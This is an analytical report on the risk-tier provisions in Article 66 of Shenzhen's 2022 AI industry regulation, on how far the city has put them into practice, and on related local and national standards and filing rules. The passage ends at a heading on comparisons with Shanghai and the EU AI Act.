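# Risk tiers in Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulation and how far they have been put into practice

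## The 2022 regulation and the agencies responsible for it

The Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry (the Shenzhen regulation) are a local law in Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong province in southern China. The standing committee of the city's legislature, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, adopted the regulation on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November 2022. The congress describes it as China's first legislation devoted to the AI industry. Most of it concerns research, data, computing power and the spread of AI products. Article 66, in a short chapter on governance, requires the city to supervise AI applications according to their risk. High-risk applications must be assessed before use, and the rest are subject to lighter procedures. The article leaves the city government to set out the details in separate measures.

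Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters in Shenzhen, and the city had over 1,300 AI-related firms, the second-highest number in the country, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022). The regulation reflects this by devoting most of its articles to developing the industry. The Chinese text, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), has 73 articles in seven chapters. Fifty of them (Articles 13 to 62) deal with basic research, infrastructure, applications, and support such as land, finance and the recruitment of specialists, while the governance chapter has ten.

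### Special economic zone legislation

Shenzhen's legislature can make two kinds of local law, which the Shenzhen Municipal People's Government describes in a consultation draft of its rules on government law-making, *深圳市人民政府立法工作规程（试行）*. Ordinary city regulations cover matters such as urban management, environmental protection and historic heritage. They need the approval of the provincial legislature's standing committee and must not conflict with national or provincial law. Special economic zone regulations rest on an authorization from the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. They must respect the constitution, but only the "basic principles" of national laws and the State Council's administrative regulations. Shenzhen can therefore use them to depart from the detailed provisions of national law when it wants to try something new.

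The Shenzhen regulation is of this second kind, and Article 1 of the Chinese text includes the wording about basic principles. The standard English translation, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the phrase only as "relevant laws and administrative regulations", so an English reader could easily miss how much latitude the city had.

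The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) limits Shenzhen's freedom to legislate by reserving certain matters for national law, including crimes and their punishments, restrictions on personal freedom and the basic civil system. The Shenzhen regulation sets no fines of its own. Article 72 prohibits various harmful uses of AI but refers for penalties to the Civil Code and to legislation on national security, personal information and consumer protection.

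The city government also makes rules itself, without a vote of the congress, and these rank below both kinds of regulation. It can make them to carry out higher-level law or to meet administrative needs, and a special economic zone regulation can authorize them. The measures that Article 66 calls for (the Article 66 measures) would fit this category. Under the consultation draft, a department writes such a rule, the government's legal office reviews it and normally invites public comment for at least 30 days, a government meeting deliberates on it, and the mayor signs it for publication in the city gazette. If Shenzhen made the Article 66 measures in this form, the process should leave a public record.

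Shenzhen legislated first because the central authorities had allowed it to. *Shenzhen Announces Comprehensive Pilot Reforms Plan amid 40th SEZ Anniversary* (Baruzzi, 2020) reports that the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued a reform plan for the city on 11 October 2020, covering 2020 to 2025. Under the plan, Shenzhen was to create institutions by 2022 that other places could copy. An accompanying list of 40 powers, *深圳建设中国特色社会主义先行示范区综合改革试点首批授权事项清单* (General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council), widened the scope of the city's special-zone legislation. Item 21 gave Shenzhen the right to experiment first in several fields, with AI listed first, followed by driverless vehicles, big data, biomedicine, healthcare, information services and personal bankruptcy.

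The list words this as a right, but the official interpretation, which the congress published with the regulation and CSET also translated, describes it as something the plan "requires". When the congress received the draft in June 2021, it said that the text would serve as a pilot for national AI legislation, as Deng reported in *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development*. China had no national law on the AI industry at the time.

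### Division of duties

Shenzhen's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology (the bureau) is the main department responsible for the AI industry. Article 6 also lists eighteen other departments, from public security to health, together with the cyberspace authorities.

| Body | Main duties, with article numbers |
|---|---|
| City government | Coordinates AI development and security (5); promotes testing and certification platforms, including ones that assess ethical and security risks (36); sets up an AI ethics committee (65); supervises by risk, together with its departments, and makes the Article 66 measures (66) |
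| The bureau | Leads work on the industry's development (6); drafts the city's AI development plan and reports on it each year (7, 62); handles the ethics committee's daily work (65); monitors AI's effects on the economy and society, with other departments (67); receives reports of violations (70) |
| Market regulator | Builds a system of local AI standards with the bureau and other departments (8) |
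| Science and technology innovation department | Runs social experiments on how AI affects behavior, incomes, employment and fairness (67) |
| AI ethics committee | Drafts ethical and security norms; studies the effects of data and algorithms; publishes guidelines and white papers; assesses and supervises firms' compliance with the norms (65) |

Supervision is spread across many departments. Article 10 requires "relevant departments" to write rules and standards suited to new AI technologies and to practice graded and categorized supervision (分级分类监管), which varies with the level of risk and the type of application. It names no lead department for this task. Article 6 does name a lead department, but for industrial development. It also describes the other departments, including the police and the cyberspace authorities, as responsible for developing the AI industry within their own fields.

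The market regulator's role could be important in practice because standards are one of the two instruments Article 10 mentions, and a technical standard can define test methods or risk levels without new legislation. Article 8 makes the bureau a partner in that work too.

The bureau both promotes the AI industry and helps oversee it. It may give firms money to upgrade their operations with AI (Article 41), and it publishes lists of applications for which the city wants suppliers (Article 43). It must also publicize the industry's achievements and guide public opinion (Article 61). At the same time, it receives complaints about AI firms and does the daily work of the committee that is supposed to check on them. One argument for this arrangement is that the bureau probably knows the local firms better than any other department. But a department responsible for an industry's growth has a reason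 to be lenient with it, and the regulation contains no safeguard against this, such as a separate secretariat for the committee or a rule on conflicts of interest.

Article 65 sets no deadline for creating the ethics committee, does not specify who should sit on it, and gives it no power to punish firms. The committee's mandate concerns ethical and security norms rather than the risk tiers. It has no express role in deciding which applications are high-risk, and Article 66 does not mention the committee.

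### From the 2021 draft to the final text

The draft reached the congress on 28 June 2021, fourteen months before adoption. DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), a notice from the following day, summarized the draft, which would shorten the approval process for AI products and services entering the market, create a risk management system for new technologies, support trials of low-risk AI and set up an ethics committee. The congress published the text on 14 July and took comments until 30 July.

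The final regulation kept much of the draft. China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that the draft included "inclusive and prudent supervision", and the final Article 10 uses nearly the same terms. The provision for trials became Article 44, which lets firms test low-risk products that lack a national or local standard if they meet advanced international ones. It excludes areas involving national security, the public interest or personal safety. The definition of AI became shorter. The draft included the ability to research and develop theories and methods for simulating human intelligence, but the final Article 2 covers only the simulation, extension or expansion of that intelligence by computers or equipment they control.

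The final regulation dropped several proposals to speed up adoption. The best documented is a fast-track review for medical AI. According to China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the draft encouraged but did not require hospitals to create streamlined reviews for testing AI products. South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub* reported in September 2022 that the final text omitted this proposal and "simply encourages" medical institutions to adopt AI tools. This slightly overstates the change, because Article 46 also encourages hospitals to recognize one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials for medical devices, expressly to make trials of AI devices more efficient, and allows the use of inspection reports from approved third parties.

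The final text also omits the priority for AI in government procurement that Deng had reported in the draft. Article 38 still requires public bodies to take the lead in using AI but does not mention procurement. The final text also has no general provision to shorten approvals for AI products. None of the sources explains these deletions. The drafters may have been cautious because national rules apply to both medical devices and procurement, but this is a guess.

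A change of more consequence for the risk tiers concerns a list of five "ethical safety" risks. A second notice under the same heading, DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), reproduced it from the July draft:

- AI whose behavior or influence goes beyond what people intended, understand and can control, with harm to society;
- unreasonable use, including abuse and misuse;
- infringement of citizens' basic rights, including those to personal safety, property and privacy;
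- judgments about particular groups that damage fairness and justice;
- damage to social trust and social values.

The draft required organizations and individuals engaged in AI research and application to evaluate their own work for the risks on this list. The list did not define high-risk AI or give the city criteria for sorting applications into levels. The accounts of the draft by DataGuidance, China Justice Observer and China Briefing do not describe separate procedures for high-risk and lower-risk applications, and they leave open whether the draft contained the tiers at all.

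The final regulation kept the duty to assess risks but dropped the draft's list. Article 72 requires those who research or apply AI to assess the risk of possible adverse effects on "national interests, public security, commercial order, and personal rights and interests". The last of these roughly corresponds to the draft's item on basic rights. Fairness is covered separately, by bans on discriminating against users by race, gender, nationality, ethnicity or religion and on using algorithms for price discrimination. For AI that escapes human control, the final text has only the general principle, in Articles 4 and 63, that AI should be "secure and controllable", and it omits social trust. A firm carrying out the assessment in 2022 therefore had less guidance than the draft would have given it, and the city lost a list it might have adapted when it came to define its risk levels.

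### The official reasons for supervising by risk

The congress gave three reasons for legislating. The first two were to carry out national strategy and to make Shenzhen a world center of the AI industry. Only the third concerned governance: the city needed rules to deal with the problems of security, privacy and fairness that AI had raised. The interpretation sums up the approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation".

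The congress wanted to keep "sufficient flexibility and space for industrial development" while holding to a bottom line (底线), a common term in Chinese policy for a limit that nobody may cross. It expected supervision that varied with risk, setting and reach to produce an "inclusive and prudent" method. Article 10 pairs that phrase with the principle of encouraging innovation. The phrase means roughly that regulators should give new products room to develop while watching for harm. The interpretation does not spell out the argument further, but the logic seems to be that a single procedure for every product would burden harmless ones if it were strict and let dangerous ones through if it were light.

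The bottom line consists mainly of the prohibitions in Article 72, which protect national security, the public interest and individual rights. It applies to every AI application, however low its risk, and the tiers govern what remains lawful.

The risk tiers also had a use in promoting the industry. The interpretation describes graded supervision as the basis for a new system of market access, in which low-risk products could go to trial before any national or local standard existed. On this reading, a low-risk label benefits a firm because it gives access to the trials under Article 44. The city therefore needed a workable definition of low risk to promote the industry, whether or not it also wanted to restrain it. The interpretation gives no example of an application at any level of risk. In September 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that the government still planned to define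 low, medium and high risk.

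## What Article 66 requires at each level of risk

The three short paragraphs of Article 66 cover the factors that supervisors must consider, the supervisory model for each level of risk, and the separate measures. The official interpretation repeats the first paragraph almost word for word but does not explain the procedures in the second, so readers must infer their meaning mainly from the wording.

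### Factors and levels

The first paragraph of Article 66 lists three factors for supervisors to consider: an application's risk level, the scenario in which people use it, and the scope of its influence. In the Chinese text from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, the list ends with 等, roughly "and so on", so supervisors may consider other circumstances.

Risk level is only one factor in this list, yet the second paragraph assigns procedures by risk level alone. Scenario and scope may help determine the level, so a tool used on millions of people could count as riskier than the same tool used on a few hundred. Or supervisors may set the level on some other basis and use scenario and scope to decide how closely to watch an application within its level. The first reading seems more natural, since it is hard to judge risk without knowing where and how widely people use a product. Under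 that reading, a product could become high-risk simply by gaining users.

Article 66 applies to "AI applications", but the regulation defines AI and the AI industry without defining "application". If the word has its ordinary meaning, the same language model could fall into one tier when a firm uses it to draft advertisements and another when a bank uses it to screen borrowers.

The Chinese text doesn't make clear whether there are two or three risk levels. It refers to high risk (高风险) and 中低风险, a compound of "medium" and "low". CSET translates the compound as "low and moderate-risk", and AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) has "medium- and low-risk". Both imply three levels, which matches the government's plan as the South China Morning Post reported it, but the compound could also describe a single band. The distinction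 makes no difference under Article 66, which applies the same model to medium and low risk. It matters under Article 44, which allows trials only for low-risk products, so the city must also separate low risk from medium risk.

Article 66 gives no criteria for separating the risk levels. It does not mention the severity or likelihood of harm, and unlike the European Union's AI Act, it has no list of high-risk uses. Criteria may eventually come from the national level. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* reports that a national standards committee released draft methods for grading AI applications in July 2026.

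Article 66 also does not specify who classifies an application. The city government and its departments carry out the supervision, so they would presumably make the final decision, but they could let firms classify their own products first. The article provides no way to settle disagreements between departments, or between a department and a firm.

### The two supervisory models

Each model consists of two procedures. The regulation defines none of the four terms, so the meanings below follow ordinary usage.

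| Term | Risk level | Meaning | What Article 66 leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante assessment (事前评估) | High | Evaluation of an application before use | Who carries it out; against what criteria; whether a poor result prevents use |
| Risk warning (风险预警) | High | Early warning of emerging risks | Who issues the warning; who receives it; what they must do in response |
| Prior disclosure (事前披露) | Medium and low | Making information available before use | What information; whether it goes to regulators, users or the public |
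| After-the-fact tracking (事后跟踪) | Medium and low | Following an application once it is in use | Who does it; how long it lasts; what happens if a problem appears |

In the first and last terms, the Chinese words for the timing mean "beforehand" and "afterwards", though AGORA's translations, "pre-process evaluation" and "post-process tracking", might suggest stages in a technical process. The Chinese words do not specify which event they refer to, which could be the first sale, the first use by a particular customer or the start of a trial. Developers often update software every few weeks, and Article 66 does not specify whether an update requires a new assessment or disclosure.

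Article 66 does not mention permits or licenses, so the city could let a firm file its assessment and go ahead, or it could try to make the firm wait for clearance. The surrounding articles suggest three possible assessors: the firm itself, which must assess its own products under Article 72; the testing platforms in Article 36, which are to offer assessments of ethical and security risks; and the ethics committee in Article 65, which assesses whether firms follow its norms. Self-assessment would be the easiest to arrange, but Article 72 already requires it for every product, so the high-risk tier would add little if it required only that. This is a reason to think that Article 66 means an outside assessor, though the wording allows either.

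The Chinese term translated here as "warning" (预警) is the usual term for early warning, as with storms, though "risk warning" can suggest a label for users in English. The Chinese meaning fits a system for detecting trouble before it spreads. Because the warning is part of a supervisory model, a regulator would probably issue it, using information from the firms.

Read literally, the two models are alternatives, so the higher tier does not include the lower tier's duties. Regulators would track a shop's chatbot after release but not a surgical robot. That would be strange, and early warning probably requires some monitoring during use. The lack of disclosure is a more serious gap, because neither high-risk procedure involves giving information to the public. People could know less about high-risk applications than about lower-risk ones unless the Article 66 measures apply the lower tier's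 procedures to both tiers.

### Whether Article 66 binds companies

The wording suggests that Article 66 directs regulators and does not by itself impose duties on companies. Its first paragraph addresses the city government and its departments. In the second, according to CSET, applications "shall adopt" a regulatory model (监管模式), but it is authorities that operate such a model. Other articles name the parties they bind. Article 69 requires AI enterprises to train their staff in ethical and security risks. Article 71 requires providers to explain, in terms the public can understand, algorithms used in public decision-making or in business that involves the public interest. Article 72 addresses "organizations and individuals" engaged in AI research and application.

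A company reading only Article 66 would not know its tier, what to disclose or to whom. Its specific duties would need to come from further rules, and without them the article would be hard to breach. It is still reasonable to read the article as placing a duty on companies. The Chinese text uses 应当 ("shall"), the standard word for a legal duty, and companies would have to act once the system was running, because often only an application's developer or user has the information that prior disclosure calls for.

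Article 66 could give those rules their legal basis. Under the Legislation Law, as published by the National People's Congress, a local government rule can add to the obligations of people or organizations only if it has a basis in a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation. The city could cite Article 66 if it required firms to disclose information or submit to an assessment. The legal basis for a rule banning any application that failed its assessment would be more doubtful, because a firm could argue that the article authorizes only assessment and warning.

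The content of the measures would also affect how the city made them. The adopted version of its law-making procedures, the Shenzhen Municipal Justice Bureau's *Rules for the Legislative Work of Shenzhen Municipal People's Government (Trial)* (2021), exempts a rule from public consultation if it neither reduces citizens' rights nor increases their obligations. Measures that only organized the regulators' own work might appear without a public draft. Measures imposing duties would normally need consultation, except in emergencies and other "inappropriate" circumstances. The government's legal office organizes the drafting when several departments share responsibility or it is unclear which one is in charge. Article 66 names no lead department, so the drafting could fall to that office instead of the bureau that also promotes the industry.

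Article 66 sets no deadline for the measures. When a national law requires supporting rules, the Legislation Law gives state bodies one year to make them, unless the national law sets another period, and they must explain any delay to the national legislature's standing committee. This deadline does not directly cover rules required by a local regulation. Local congresses need only refer to the section containing it when they set their own procedures for handling bills. If the same period had applied to Shenzhen's measures, it would have ended on 1 November 2023.

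### Standards, trials and prohibited acts

Article 10 requires departments to write their own rules and standards for AI, so they can act without waiting for the city government's Article 66 measures. The health department, for example, could grade medical applications on its own. But two departments might then grade the same product differently.

Article 44 is the only provision that attaches a benefit, access to trials, to a risk level. Its exception for national security, the public interest and personal safety applies to the area of use, so a harmless product may be ineligible if a firm wants to try it in a sensitive setting. The article covers only products without a national or local standard, so fewer products qualify for trials as the city writes more standards. Article 44 does not exempt trials from Article 66, so a low-risk product on trial would still be subject to prior disclosure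 and after-the-fact tracking.

Besides assessing risk, firms must check their products against ethical and security norms, whatever the level of risk, under the first paragraph of Article 72. They do not have to publish the results or submit them to anyone. National authorities have since issued interim measures on the ethical review of AI activities (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*), so firms cannot rely on the Shenzhen text alone for their review duties.

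The second paragraph of Article 72 lists seven kinds of prohibited act. The first six are endangering national security or the public interest, violating privacy, offering products that endanger physical or mental health, discriminating against users, exploiting consumers through algorithms, and misusing "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. The seventh covers all other acts that violate laws, regulations or ethical and security norms.

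The penalty clause in the third paragraph covers violations of "the preceding paragraph" (前款), meaning the list of prohibited acts. It does not directly cover failure to carry out the risk assessment in the first paragraph, and it does not mention Article 66, which has no penalty clause of its own.

A regulator might try to close this gap with the seventh item, arguing that a firm that skips its assessment violates a regulation, namely the Shenzhen one. Even if that argument succeeded, the regulator would need to find a suitable penalty in other legislation. The argument is even weaker for Article 66, because a firm cannot easily violate an instruction addressed to the government.

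### A hospital diagnostic assistant

Suppose a Shenzhen hospital wants to use software that reads chest scans and suggests a diagnosis to the doctor. Article 46 encourages hospitals to use AI for image processing and decision support, but that does not make the software low-risk. A patient could die if a tumor is missed, which is a strong reason to put the software in the high-risk tier, though a doctor who checks every suggestion reduces the danger. Article 66 does not indicate how much weight to give human review.

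If the software is high-risk, it needs an ex ante assessment and comes under the risk warning system. The developer, the hospital, the health department or a testing platform might carry out the assessment. Medical devices also go through separate national procedures, and Article 46 refers to clinical trials and registration inspections for them. Article 66 does not specify whether these procedures count as the ex ante assessment or the city would require another one. The software would need only prior disclosure and tracking if the city classified it as medium-risk.

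The hospital almost certainly cannot use Article 44 to try out the software, even if the city calls it low-risk, because diagnosis involves personal safety. Article 72 requires both the developer, which researches AI, and the hospital, which applies it, to assess the software's risks. If the software endangers patients' health or misuses their scans, the prohibitions apply, and other legislation sets the penalties.

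### A shop's customer-service chatbot

A chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns would probably be rated low-risk. Under Article 66, the shop or its supplier would face prior disclosure and after-the-fact tracking, as it would with a medium rating. The article doesn't require any particular form of either, so disclosure might mean a notice telling customers that they are talking to a machine, or a form sent to the bureau before launch. Tracking might mean that the supplier keeps records of complaints, or that officials inspect the chatbot from time to time.

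The choice between low and medium risk matters if the shop wants to use Article 44. Under that article, a low-risk chatbot could go to trial if no national or local standard covered it and it met advanced international standards. The shop could not use Article 44 for a medium-risk chatbot, though the article does not prohibit launching one in the ordinary way.

Article 72 sets the clearest limit on the chatbot by prohibiting the use of algorithms for price discrimination at any level of risk. The shop would break this rule if the chatbot quoted higher prices to customers whose past purchases suggest they can afford them, and it could face a penalty under consumer protection law.

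The answer is less clear if the shop later lets the chatbot recommend medicines, or if a platform with millions of customers adopts the same software. The first change alters the scenario and the second alters the scope of influence, both of which are factors in the first paragraph of Article 66. The article has no procedure for moving an application to a higher tier and does not require anyone to report the change.

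## What Shenzhen has issued to apply the tiers

Four years after the Shenzhen regulation took effect, initial searches have found no published text of the Article 66 measures and no catalogue of high-risk applications. The city may still have issued them, because those searches did not systematically check the city gazette, the government's legislative plans or the bureau's notices. Shenzhen has written or planned technical standards for particular uses of AI, and it approves self-driving vehicles in advance under a separate regulation. Many of the other controls on AI firms in the city come from national authorities.

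### The search for the Article 66 measures

If Shenzhen had issued a government rule to apply the tiers, it would have appeared in the city gazette, normally after a public consultation. Law firms and consultancies follow Chinese AI rules closely and would probably have noticed it. When national standard-setters proposed a scale for grading AI applications in July 2026, China Briefing called it "the missing connective tissue" and did not mention any scheme in Shenzhen.

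This reasoning is weaker for internal guidance, which does not require a public draft. A department could be using an unpublished list of applications it considers high-risk. Such a list would make little difference to companies, since they couldn't read it to follow its criteria.

It is also unclear whether the city has set up the AI ethics committee.

### Standards for particular uses

Each year the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation publishes a plan of the local standards it wants written, with a lead drafter, a responsible department and a deadline for each. The 2024 plan (*2024 年深圳市地方标准计划项目汇总表*) has 195 entries, and the 2025 plan (*2025 年深圳市地方标准计划项目汇总表*) has 175. Thirteen entries in the two plans deal directly with AI.

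| Plan | Subject | Lead drafter | Responsible department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grading of AI companies | Shenzhen AI industry association | The bureau |
| 2024 | Generative AI in health care | Municipal health data center | Health commission |
| 2024 | Large models in finance | Fintech testing center | Party committee's finance office |
| 2024 | Compliance of trade in generative AI services | Shenzhen Data Exchange | Data bureau and cyberspace office |
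| 2025 | AI in primary and secondary schools | Municipal education technology center | Education bureau |
| 2025 | Humanoid robots in manufacturing | UBTech, a robot maker | Science and technology innovation bureau |
| 2025 | Architecture of robots for government services | Futian district's AI industry office | Science and technology innovation bureau |
| 2025 | Ethical risks of intelligent robots | Futian district's AI industry office | Science and technology innovation bureau |
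| 2025 | Machine vision for industrial inspection | Shenzhen AI industry association | The bureau |
| 2025 | AI content generation | Shenzhen AI industry association | The bureau |
| 2025 | AI algorithms for public video data | Police video unit | Public security bureau |
| 2025 | AI in medical services | University of Hong Kong–Shenzhen Hospital | Health commission |
| 2025 | Intellectual property in AI data | An intellectual property firm | Market regulator |

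Judging by the titles, none of these is a general classification of AI applications by risk. The standard for grading AI companies ranks firms, and a firm with an excellent grade could still sell a dangerous product. The guide on the ethical risks of robots is closer to the subject of Article 66, but any risk levels it contains would apply only to robots. A district office for the AI industry leads the drafting of the guide, and the plan does not list the ethics committee as a participant, although the committee's main task is ethical norms.

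The guide on public video data covers a use with obvious risks to privacy and personal freedom. The police lead the drafting and are likely to be among the main users of such algorithms. Huawei also takes part in the drafting. The plan doesn't list an outside assessor or a body that represents the people on camera.

All thirteen AI standards are recommended, because national law generally makes local standards voluntary. A firm can ignore them unless a law, a contract or a tender requires compliance. The only mandatory entries in the two plans concern air pollution, such as limits on volatile chemicals in hair spray. Local standards alone could not have replaced the Article 66 measures, but the city could have put the criteria in a standard and made a rule that referred to it.

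Shenzhen does write grading standards for other hazards. The 2024 plan includes a guide for grading industrial firms' use of dangerous chemicals, and the 2025 plan includes one for grading the risk that gales and rainstorms pose to different areas.

The plans are an incomplete record. They list standards the regulator wanted, but don't show whether anyone finished them, although the deadlines (31 October 2025 for the first plan and 31 October 2026 for the second) have passed. The city's standard on medical AI governance appears in neither plan, so a general classification could also exist without being listed.

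### The standard on medical AI governance

The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's standard *Comprehensive evaluation indicator system for medical artificial intelligence governance* (DB4403/T 634—2025) took effect on 1 July 2025. The city's health commission proposed the standard and drafted it with Southern Medical University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and two other bodies. It covers software that uses AI for a medical purpose, whether standalone or part of a device.

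The standard gives evaluators a list of things to examine. It has three broad indicators, which divide into six and then into eighteen.

| Broad indicator | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and utility | Safety | Data security; privacy; quality of care |
| | Utility | Extent of use; fit with medical work; users' experience |
| Risk | Risks within the technology | Algorithms; training data; generated content |
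| | Risks from its application | Public safety; ethics; economy and society |
| Health economics | Efficiency | Cost; scale; allocation of resources |
| | Benefit | Economic; social; health |

Some definitions are fairly specific. Evaluators of algorithm risk should test whether a model is robust, works on new data and produces results that can be explained. For training data, they should check scientific validity, legal compliance and protection against deliberately corrupted data. The health indicator uses disability-adjusted life years, a measure of the healthy life that people lose to illness, disability and early death. Other definitions are close to circular. The standard defines public safety risk as the potential public safety risk of using the technology.

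The standard does not sort applications by risk. Its introduction mentions "classified management" (分类管理), but the standard defines no classes. It also has no scores, weights or thresholds, so two evaluators could both follow the text and reach different conclusions about the same product.

An evaluator of the software that reads chest scans could test it on images from another hospital's machines, trace the source of its training data and ask whether doctors catch more tumors with its help. The evaluator might conclude that the software is unsafe, but the standard has no "high-risk" category and does not require the hospital to stop using the software.

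The full evaluation also could not take place before use, because the efficiency indicators compare medical services before and after the technology is introduced. The evaluator therefore needs data from hospitals that have already adopted it. A hospital could use the safety and risk indicators for an ex ante assessment and leave the economic ones until later, but the standard does not divide them this way.

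The bibliography lists Shenzhen's data regulation and the national rules on generative AI, but not the Shenzhen AI regulation or any measures under Article 66. The drafters would have had good reason to cite such measures if they had existed by June 2025. But their absence is weak evidence that there were none, because the drafters also left out the AI regulation, which did exist. The omissions do suggest that the health commission was not trying to carry out Article 66 when it wrote the standard.

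### Lists of application scenarios

The city has also repeatedly published lists of AI application scenarios (应用场景), a term close to one of the factors in Article 66. Article 43 provides for these lists, in which public bodies or companies describe tasks they want AI to perform so that suppliers can respond.

The lists do not rank the scenarios by risk, so a request for software to help diagnose patients could appear beside one for a parking chatbot, with no sign that the first needs more scrutiny. The lists might still be a practical starting point for the Article 66 measures, because each entry describes a use and identifies someone who wants it. The city could add a provisional risk level to each entry and ask for an assessment before the buyer chooses a supplier.

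### Prior approval for self-driving vehicles

Shenzhen has a much more developed system for self-driving vehicles, under its Regulations on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles. These took effect on 1 August 2022, three months before the AI regulation, and the city amended them in May 2026. The original version covered three levels of automation: conditional, high and full. Before a vehicle could go on the road, its model had to be listed in a national or Shenzhen product catalogue, and the traffic police had to register the vehicle. Firms also had to apply before testing vehicles in traffic. Fully automated vehicles without a driver could run only in areas and on roads that the traffic police had designated.

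For vehicles, the city settled several matters that Article 66 leaves open. It specified which authorities a manufacturer had to approach and at what stage, and required their approval before a vehicle could go on the road. It also required onboard equipment to record driving data, which investigators could use after a crash.

The vehicle regulation is not an application of the high-risk tier. It came first, does not depend on Article 66, and sorts vehicles by how much they drive themselves rather than by how dangerous they are. A driverless shuttle moving at walking pace around a campus may be safer than a car on a motorway whose driver must take over at short notice.

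The example shows that Shenzhen can require prior approval for an AI product when it legislates for that product specifically. Vehicles were probably an easy case, because the police already registered cars and manufacturers were used to safety tests. Most software has no comparable system, so a city department that wanted to assess a recruitment tool, for example, would have to build one.

National requirements for these vehicles are also becoming stricter. Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has completed the final draft of a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems and opened it for comment from 17 to 24 June 2026. The draft sets technical requirements and provides for confirmation tests and inspection of a safety file. The proposed start date is 1 July 2027.

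### National filing and ethics review

National authorities began to regulate generative AI less than a year after the Shenzhen regulation took effect. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the system with its local offices. According to China Briefing, firms had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025 and registered another 48 services in March 2026. Agencies that help with a filing reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000).

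The regulator enforces these duties. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest written partly with AI tools, summarizes the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026. Its targets included firms that had not filed their models. Authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. Huawei added a check for generative AI filings to its app store, and Guangdong's internet regulator set up a system to coordinate local departments. On 15 July the national regulator announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Huawei's and Apple's.

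The filing system constrains a Shenzhen firm with a public chatbot more immediately than Article 66 does, but it selects services on different grounds. It covers content generated for the public and gives special weight to influence over public opinion, so a general-purpose chatbot can face more scrutiny before launch than software that reads scans inside a hospital. The shop's chatbot for deliveries and returns would probably need only a lighter registration with the local internet regulator if its supplier had already filed the model.

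The interim measures also call for graded and categorized supervision, and they leave the detailed rules to national departments. Shenzhen may be waiting for those rules, or for a national AI law, which China's economic planning agency promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up, as Merits & Tree noted. If the city wrote its own tiers now, it might soon have to rewrite them. This would be an understandable reason for delay in 2026, but less so for the first months after November 2022, before the national measures existed.

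National ethics review is another way to scrutinize AI applications before use. A pilot is under way in 2026, though it is unclear whether it covers Shenzhen. A review could examine some of the same dangers as an ex ante assessment, but it would not by itself place an application in an Article 66 tier.

### The draft national standard with five levels

Among national proposals, a draft standard on classifying and grading AI applications comes closest to supplying criteria for the tiers. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued it on 15 July 2026, according to Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*.

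According to China Briefing, a developer or operator first classifies an application by the setting in which people use it, the task it performs and how capable and autonomous it is. The firm then estimates how likely each risk is and how serious its effects would be. The result is one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The highest level that applies determines the overall grade. An appendix lists risks in five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, human cognition and ethics.

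If the shop's chatbot started to recommend medicines, its answers about deliveries would still pose little risk, but the possibility of harmful medical advice would set the grade for the whole application. China Briefing also expects firms to reassess their applications as they change, which would help with changes in risk that Article 66 does not address.

The draft's criteria would fit fairly well with Article 66, which sets out procedures but no criteria. The draft does not attach procedures to its five levels, so Shenzhen would still need to decide which of them count as high-risk. Drawing the line at "relatively serious" would require ex ante assessments for many more products than drawing it at "major". The draft's "low" level could also determine which products qualify for trials under Article 44.

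A firm that grades itself has a reason to understate its risks if it expects a higher level to bring a stricter procedure, so the city would need some way to check the grades. National standards of this type are also usually voluntary, though according to China Briefing, regulators often use them to judge compliance with binding laws, and state-owned firms may require them in tenders.

The reported deadline for comments, 13 September 2027, is probably a year too late. China Briefing gives that date and remarks on the unusual length of the consultation, and a policy tracker entry, Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on National Standard*, has the same date. But TC260 normally seems to allow 60 days. The industry association USITO reported a window from 17 June to 16 August 2026 in *TC260's Five National Standards for Public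 Comments* (2026), and one from 26 August to 25 October in *TC260's Seven National Standards for Public Comments* (2026). Sixty days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026, exactly a year before the reported deadline. Both sources may have copied the mistake from the same place, and the consultation has probably closed. The committee's own notice would confirm the date.

TC260's later *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) has an appendix on principles for grading AI safety risks and another on managing the risks of AI agents. The framework is national guidance and does not assign applications to Shenzhen's tiers.

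A separate industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026, took effect on 1 November 2026. 宋 (2026) reported in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* that the standard has firms rate the risks they find in their AI systems as severe, high, medium or low. The examples concern damage to organizations, with a minor financial loss rated low and a shutdown of essential business or a leak of critical data rated severe. These ratings help a firm decide which problems to fix first. Shenzhen could not adopt them unchanged for Article 66, because an application may cause its operator little loss while seriously harming the people it affects.

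## How the tiers compare with Shanghai's regulation and the EU AI Act

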